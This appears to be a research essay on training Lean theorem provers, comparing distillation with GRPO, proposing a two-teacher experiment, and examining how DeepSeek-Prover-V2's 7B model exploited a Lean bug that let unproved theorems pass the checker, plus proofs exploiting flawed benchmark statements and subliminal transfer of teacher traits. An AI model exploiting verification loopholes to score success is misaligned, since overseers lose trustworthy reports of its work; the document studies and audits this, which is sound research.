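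Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 10,000 statements from the Lean Workbook and could compile its work and search Mathlib during each attempt. Claude's advice can correct single tokens. In one example, the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote `π` where a copy of it with the advice in its prompt assigned 98% probability to `Real`.

Unlike GRPO, the method can therefore learn from a theorem even when every attempt at it fails. This matters for a weak starting model such as Qwen3.5-9B, which initially solved only 11% of miniF2F.

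After 200 steps, both methods had similar success rates at the first attempt. With more attempts, the distilled model had a higher success rate, and new Mathlib lemmas continued to appear in its correct proofs at a faster rate. GRPO therefore seems to have improved the first attempt partly by narrowing the range of proofs, as Yue and colleagues found in ordinary mathematics.

Claude's advice and complete correct proofs prepared the model best for GRPO. Lean's raw output was less useful, and advice from the frozen copy of the student was the least useful. The frozen copy had access to Lean's output too, so its advice was probably less useful than Claude's because Claude is more skilled. Much of the 16-point gain may therefore have come from the teacher.

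Combining GRPO with distillation did better than either method alone, so GRPO still added something that distillation had not. But the training runs were unstable. GRPO on its own eventually collapsed, and the peak scores depend partly on when it did. Narozniak and colleagues tried three learning rates for GRPO and got similar peaks, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain its lower score. The combination also did better with Qwen3-8B, where GRPO was more stable.

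Qwen3-8B had already learned from a reinforcement-trained model, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also describes. The comparison is still fair because both methods started from the same model, but it can show less about learning without reward.

### A cleaner experiment with two teachers

To isolate the effect of a teacher's reinforcement learning, researchers would need two teachers that differ only in that training. Teacher A would be a supervised prover, and teacher B would be the same prover after reinforcement learning. Both would make the same number of attempts at each theorem in a set that neither had trained on. The researchers would then train four copies of one starting model by supervised fine-tuning.

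| Student | Training proofs |
|---|---|
| a | A's proofs |
| b | B's proofs of the same theorems |
| c | All of B's proofs |
| d | A's proofs, after sampling until A has proved every theorem that B proved |

Students a and b learn from the same theorems, so b's score minus a's measures how much better B's proofs are as training data. B's proofs might be clearer or shorter, or contain useful choices like the ones that Zhang, Lu and colleagues transferred token by token. The difference could also be negative if reinforcement learning had made B's proofs too similar to one another. Any theorem that A proved and B did not would have to be left out for both students.

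Student c also trains on the theorems that only B could prove within the budget. Its score minus b's measures the value of those extra theorems. Because c has more examples as well as harder ones, all the students should train for the same number of steps, and it would help to train another student on a random subset of c's data the same size as b's.

The most important comparison is between c and d. Both learn from proofs of the same theorems, c from B's and d from A's, but A was given as many attempts as it needed. If they score alike, reinforcement learning only reduced the number of attempts needed, and a developer could have achieved the same result by giving A more attempts. If c scores higher, B's proofs contain something that A's do not, even though A has also proved every theorem. A higher score for d would suggest that A's more varied proofs are better training data once A has had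 enough attempts to find them.

The search could take a lot of compute. If A proves a theorem in 0.1% of its attempts and B proves it in 10%, A needs 1,000 attempts on average and B needs 10. At the speed Lin and colleagues reported for short proofs, finding proofs of 10,000 such theorems would take A about 135 GPU-hours and B a little over one. Provers that write long reasoning traces would need many times more GPU-hours.

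B's reinforcement learning also takes compute. A hypothetical GRPO run of 500 steps, with 8,192 proofs per step as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, would sample about 4.1 million proofs. B saves 990 attempts on each theorem, so the savings would equal the proofs sampled in the run after about 4,100 theorems, ignoring the compute used to update the weights. For a large training set, reinforcement learning would still take much less compute overall, even if it added no new ability.

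A would make most of its attempts on the hardest theorems, which these averages don't show. If half the theorems had a success rate of 1% and the other half 0.01%, A would make 99% of its attempts on the harder half. The experiment would therefore need a limit on attempts per theorem, such as 10,000. If A failed that many times, its true success rate on the theorem would probably be below 0.03%, and the researchers could set the theorem aside. Student c should then also train without those theorems, so that it still matches d. The number set aside would be a useful result, because those theorems are the best candidates for showing an ability that reinforcement learning added.

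The test would also need more problems than the 244 in miniF2F. If two students disagreed on 25 of those, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five problems, or two percentage points, which is about the gain from reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's V1.5 teacher. Several training runs would also make small differences easier to detect.

V1.5-SFT and V1.5-RL could serve as the two teachers, with V1.5-Base as the students' starting model. However, a pair with a larger gain between them would be more informative, and V1.5-SFT had already been through expert iteration. NanoProof's checkpoints before and after its reinforcement learning loop would be a cleaner choice, since the earlier checkpoint had learned almost entirely from human text and proofs. Its supervised training also took little enough compute to repeat for each student.

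Published experiments cover parts of this design. Yue and colleagues came fairly close to it by comparing a 7B base model with reinforcement-trained and distilled versions of the same model. But their distilled model learned from R1, and they had no student taught by R1's pre-trained starting model. DeepSeek's 32B experiment also lacks such a student. Narozniak and colleagues separated their method from Claude's knowledge, but did not compare a feedback model before and after reinforcement learning. A first test could leave out student d and its long search, since comparing students a, b and c would show whether the choice of teacher makes a difference worth explaining.

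## The Lean bug in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, and what else a student can inherit

An experiment with two teachers would measure how much skill a student gets from its teacher's reward training, but a student might also pick up faults. Reward training can teach a prover to write proofs that a faulty checker accepts even though they prove nothing. Supervised provers are attractive partly because nobody rewarded them for such tricks, but this advantage shrinks if they can learn the tricks from a teacher. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a documented example of a prover that writes such proofs, and Goedel-Prover-V2 later trained on its output.

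### A new skill that turned out to be a bug

In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that their 7B model, writing Lean code without a reasoning trace, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that their 671B model had missed, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems without reasoning but only 11 with it. The large model solved 16 without reasoning. The small model's proofs often used cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and Ren and colleagues saw no such proofs from the large model. They described the finding under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

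DeepSeek printed two of these proofs in an appendix. Within a day, a reader in the Lean forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) noticed that neither proof seemed to contain any difficult mathematics. Both left the main step to a search command that human authors use to find ideas. When that command finds nothing, Lean marks the step as a gap and normally prints a warning. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, certain combinations of commands suppressed the warning, and Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program relied on warnings and errors, so it counted the theorem as proved.

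The kernel never accepted a false proof. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, points out that a standard command for listing a theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem by failing with an error that the theorem did not exist. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, count at least three invalid proofs among those DeepSeek published or claimed, two for PutnamBench (both from the 7B model) and one for miniF2F.

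### The corrected scores

| Result | First reported | Corrected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671B model, PutnamBench | 49 problems | 47 | Errors in two problem statements |
| miniF2F validation set | 222 of 244 | 221 | DeepSeek withdrew one invalid proof |
| 671B model, miniF2F test set | 217 of 244 | 217 | Lean users found no invalid proofs |
| Extra PutnamBench problems solved by the 7B model | 13 | No total given in the forum thread | Several proofs used the bug |

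The count dropped from 49 to 47 because George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, removed two problems whose Lean statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than the originals. The bug did not cause the drop, since he also ran a stricter checker on all 49 proofs and reported in June 2025 that every one passed. Leang and colleagues still listed 47 in June 2026.

DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025. According to the forum thread, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug on several PutnamBench problems and repeats that the large model's outputs do not use it. Without a corrected figure for the 13 extra problems, the combined total of 62 is unreliable.

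A later audit gives a better idea of how much the bug could inflate the small model's score. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7B model on PutnamBench and used Lean to check which axioms each accepted proof depended on. They generated proofs through independent attempts and through a tree search that chose which proof plans to develop further based on Lean's verdicts.

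| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted at first | After the audit | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

At 128 attempts, almost half of the accepted solutions were invalid. Tree search produced more invalid proofs than independent sampling, but it also produced more valid ones, so the invalid share was about the same at that budget. These results come from single runs with small counts, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search method.

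The results still matter for plans to combine a predictor with a verifier. If the predictor sometimes writes false proofs and the verifier is weak, a program that searches until something passes will also find them, as NanoProof's did. Keeping reward out of training would not remove this risk at test time.

### Where the habit came from

If the 671B model never used the trick, the 7B model can't have copied it from the large model's GRPO proofs in its training data. But Ren and colleagues describe the large model's outputs in evaluation, and the model could have produced a few false proofs earlier, during training.

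The invalid miniF2F proof suggests another possible source of the trick, since the 7B model may have seen it in its supervised data. A forum user attributed the proof to the 671B model because DeepSeek had released it among that model's solutions. But the original paper lists every problem in its category as solved during the curriculum, before the finished 671B model attempted the remaining problems. If the released proof is the one collected then, it came from the small prover used in expert iteration, possibly with a plan from DeepSeek-V3. Such proofs went into the supervised data for both finished models.

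Expert iteration can easily spread this kind of fault. For the hardest theorems, a false proof may be the only one that passes, so it enters the training data with no genuine proof beside it. The next model learns to predict it like any other example. This can happen without any reward in the loss, and a single round of selection would be enough to introduce the false proof.

GRPO can spread the fault faster, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores favors rare successes. If Lean accepts m of 32 attempts, each accepted proof gets the weight

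$$\sqrt{\frac{32-m}{m}}.$$

A passing proof has a weight of 1 when half the attempts pass, but a false proof that passes while the other 31 attempts fail has a weight of about 5.6. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare trick that works on hard theorems each time it succeeds.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". DeepSeek's own provers make me doubt that this always happens. Huajian Xin, the first author of the V1.5 paper, wrote on the forum that V1.5 also relied on warning messages and that he had not seen the search command in any of its proofs. V1.5-RL had trained with GRPO under that check. The large V2 model also trained with GRPO and apparently did not learn to exploit the bug.

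I think the habit most likely became common during the small model's own GRPO stage, perhaps after a few false proofs in the supervised data introduced it. But Ren and colleagues noticed the trick in the mode without reasoning, while they describe GRPO as improving the mode with reasoning. The habit could have carried over, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Auditing the 7B checkpoint from just before GRPO would settle much of this. If that checkpoint already used the trick often, the model learned it by imitation.

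### Did Goedel-Prover-V2 inherit it?

The small model whose proofs relied on the bug was one of Goedel-Prover-V2's two teachers. Vamshi and Yang ran the same PutnamBench test and audit on the student's 8B version. It solved 18 problems with 32 independent attempts and 22 with 128, and tree search raised these totals to 26 and 36. None of its accepted proofs depended on a hidden gap.

This is good evidence that the habit is much weaker in the 8B student, if the student has it at all, than in its teacher, since the audit removed 19 of the teacher's 44 solutions in the largest run. It is weaker evidence about the reason for the difference. The Goedel team may have rejected the false proofs when it collected training data, though no published account seems to mention looking for them. The teacher may also have supplied few of them. On miniF2F, whose problems are closer to the student's training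 problems, Vamshi and Yang saw the 7B model attempt the trick occasionally, but the trick never succeeded.

They audited only proofs that Lean had accepted, so the student could still have tried the trick in proofs that Lean rejected. They also did not test the 32B version, which later generated the training proofs for Pythagoras-Prover.

Another group's paper, *Prover Agent* (2025), mentions two faults that can make checking software accept invalid proofs, and reports rerunning the student, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, to get a reliable baseline. This shows concern about the checking software and doesn't suggest that the student had learned to exploit it.

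The published files can't settle the question either. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the released proofs of three recent provers and found that Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F release contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

The other two releases did contain proofs. All 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed the strictest check, as did 186 of the 197 from the 72B Kimina-Prover. The other 11 used a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, which adds a possible source of error but does not make the proofs invalid.

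DeepSeek's perfect result covers the 438 miniF2F proofs that remained after it withdrew the invalid one from the 439 it originally released. The results Yang and colleagues report cover only miniF2F, while the small model's habit appeared mainly on PutnamBench.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A strict check can remove false proofs from a student's training data, but it misses some other faults. In *ProverBench*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) started about errors in benchmark statements, Thomas Zhu gave an example from the miniF2F test set. The original problem gives an equation containing the fourth root of 11, and the task is to find the value of a related expression. The Lean version writes the root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean evaluates 1/4 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, the assumption becomes 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false assumption,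 so the theorem would be true whatever value it gave for the expression.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from its assumption, while Kimina-Prover did not solve it. Zhu suggests that DeepSeek's model may have learned to look for mistaken assumptions like this one during reinforcement learning. One example can't establish that, because looking for contradictions is also an ordinary way to prove theorems. Either way, the proof is valid, so a better proof checker would still accept it.

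Such statements are fairly common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Some are copies of the same error, since the versions overlap. Yang and colleagues used a rougher method that compares the meaning of each Lean statement with that of the original problem. It flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as mismatched.

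The risk to a student comes mostly from machine-translated training problems, which are far more numerous than benchmark problems and receive less human attention. If a teacher has learned to exploit bad translations, Lean will accept its proofs and they will end up in the student's training data. Developers could remove many bad translations by first trying to prove a contradiction from each theorem's assumptions alone. This check would miss a statement that is consistent but much easier than the original, like the two in PutnamBench.

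### Traits that pass through harmless data

In the cases described so far, the student could learn a fault only from proofs that displayed it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers then used a teacher that had become hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its students sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had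 removed numbers with bad associations. The effect also appeared when the training data was worked solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see for very small changes. Suppose that teacher and student share the weights θ₀ and that training moves the teacher to θ₀ + v. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about Jv, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that takes a small step toward the teacher's output, with squared error as its loss, moves its weights in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

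$$v^\top J^\top J v = \lVert Jv \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

To this approximation, imitation never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because v then has no particular meaning for the student.

The provers in this literature differ in whether they share starting weights with their teachers.

| Teacher | Student | Shared origin |
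|---|---|---|
| V1.5-RL | Goedel-Prover | Yes, V1.5-Base |
| Earlier STP checkpoints | Final STP model | Yes, V1.5-SFT |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | Yes, V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both sizes | Goedel-Prover-V2 | No |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Pythagoras-Prover-32B | Yes, Qwen3-32B |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is therefore unlikely to have passed traits to Goedel-Prover-V2 through subliminal learning, and the clean audit of the 8B model is weak evidence about teacher-student pairs that do share a base model.

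Checking the proofs in Lean would not block this route. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, which differ in variable names, order of steps and choice of commands. The teacher's proofs could therefore reflect its other traits and still all be correct. Reasoning traces are even less constrained, because Lean does not check them. Skill could pass to the student the same way, so a student with its teacher's starting weights might gain something from the teacher's reward training that no one could find by reading the proofs.

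But nobody seems to have tested this with provers. The mathematical result covers small steps toward a teacher's full outputs, whereas provers train for a long time on selected samples, and V1.5-RL had already moved a long way from V1.5-Base. In the published experiments, researchers also deliberately gave the teacher the traits they studied, so those experiments do not show that GRPO on Lean proofs gives a model a general tendency to cheat that it could pass on.

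The effect may also be fairly easy to disrupt. In a 2025 follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of it to a small number of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed the transfer. If proofs behave similarly, developers could rename variables and rewrite steps before training the student. This would be safer than rewriting ordinary text, because Lean can check that each rewritten proof is still valid.

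DeepSeek's 7B model would make a convenient test case. Researchers could have it prove a large set of theorems, discard every proof that fails a strict audit or uses the suspicious search command, and use the rest to fine-tune V1.5-Base, which shares the teacher's starting weights, and Qwen3-8B, which does not. Control students would train on proofs of the same theorems from the 7B checkpoint before GRPO, if an audit found that checkpoint free of the trick. If V1.5-Base began using the trick only after training on the finished teacher's proofs, and Qwen3-8B never did, the teacher would have passed on the trick through proofs that were all valid.
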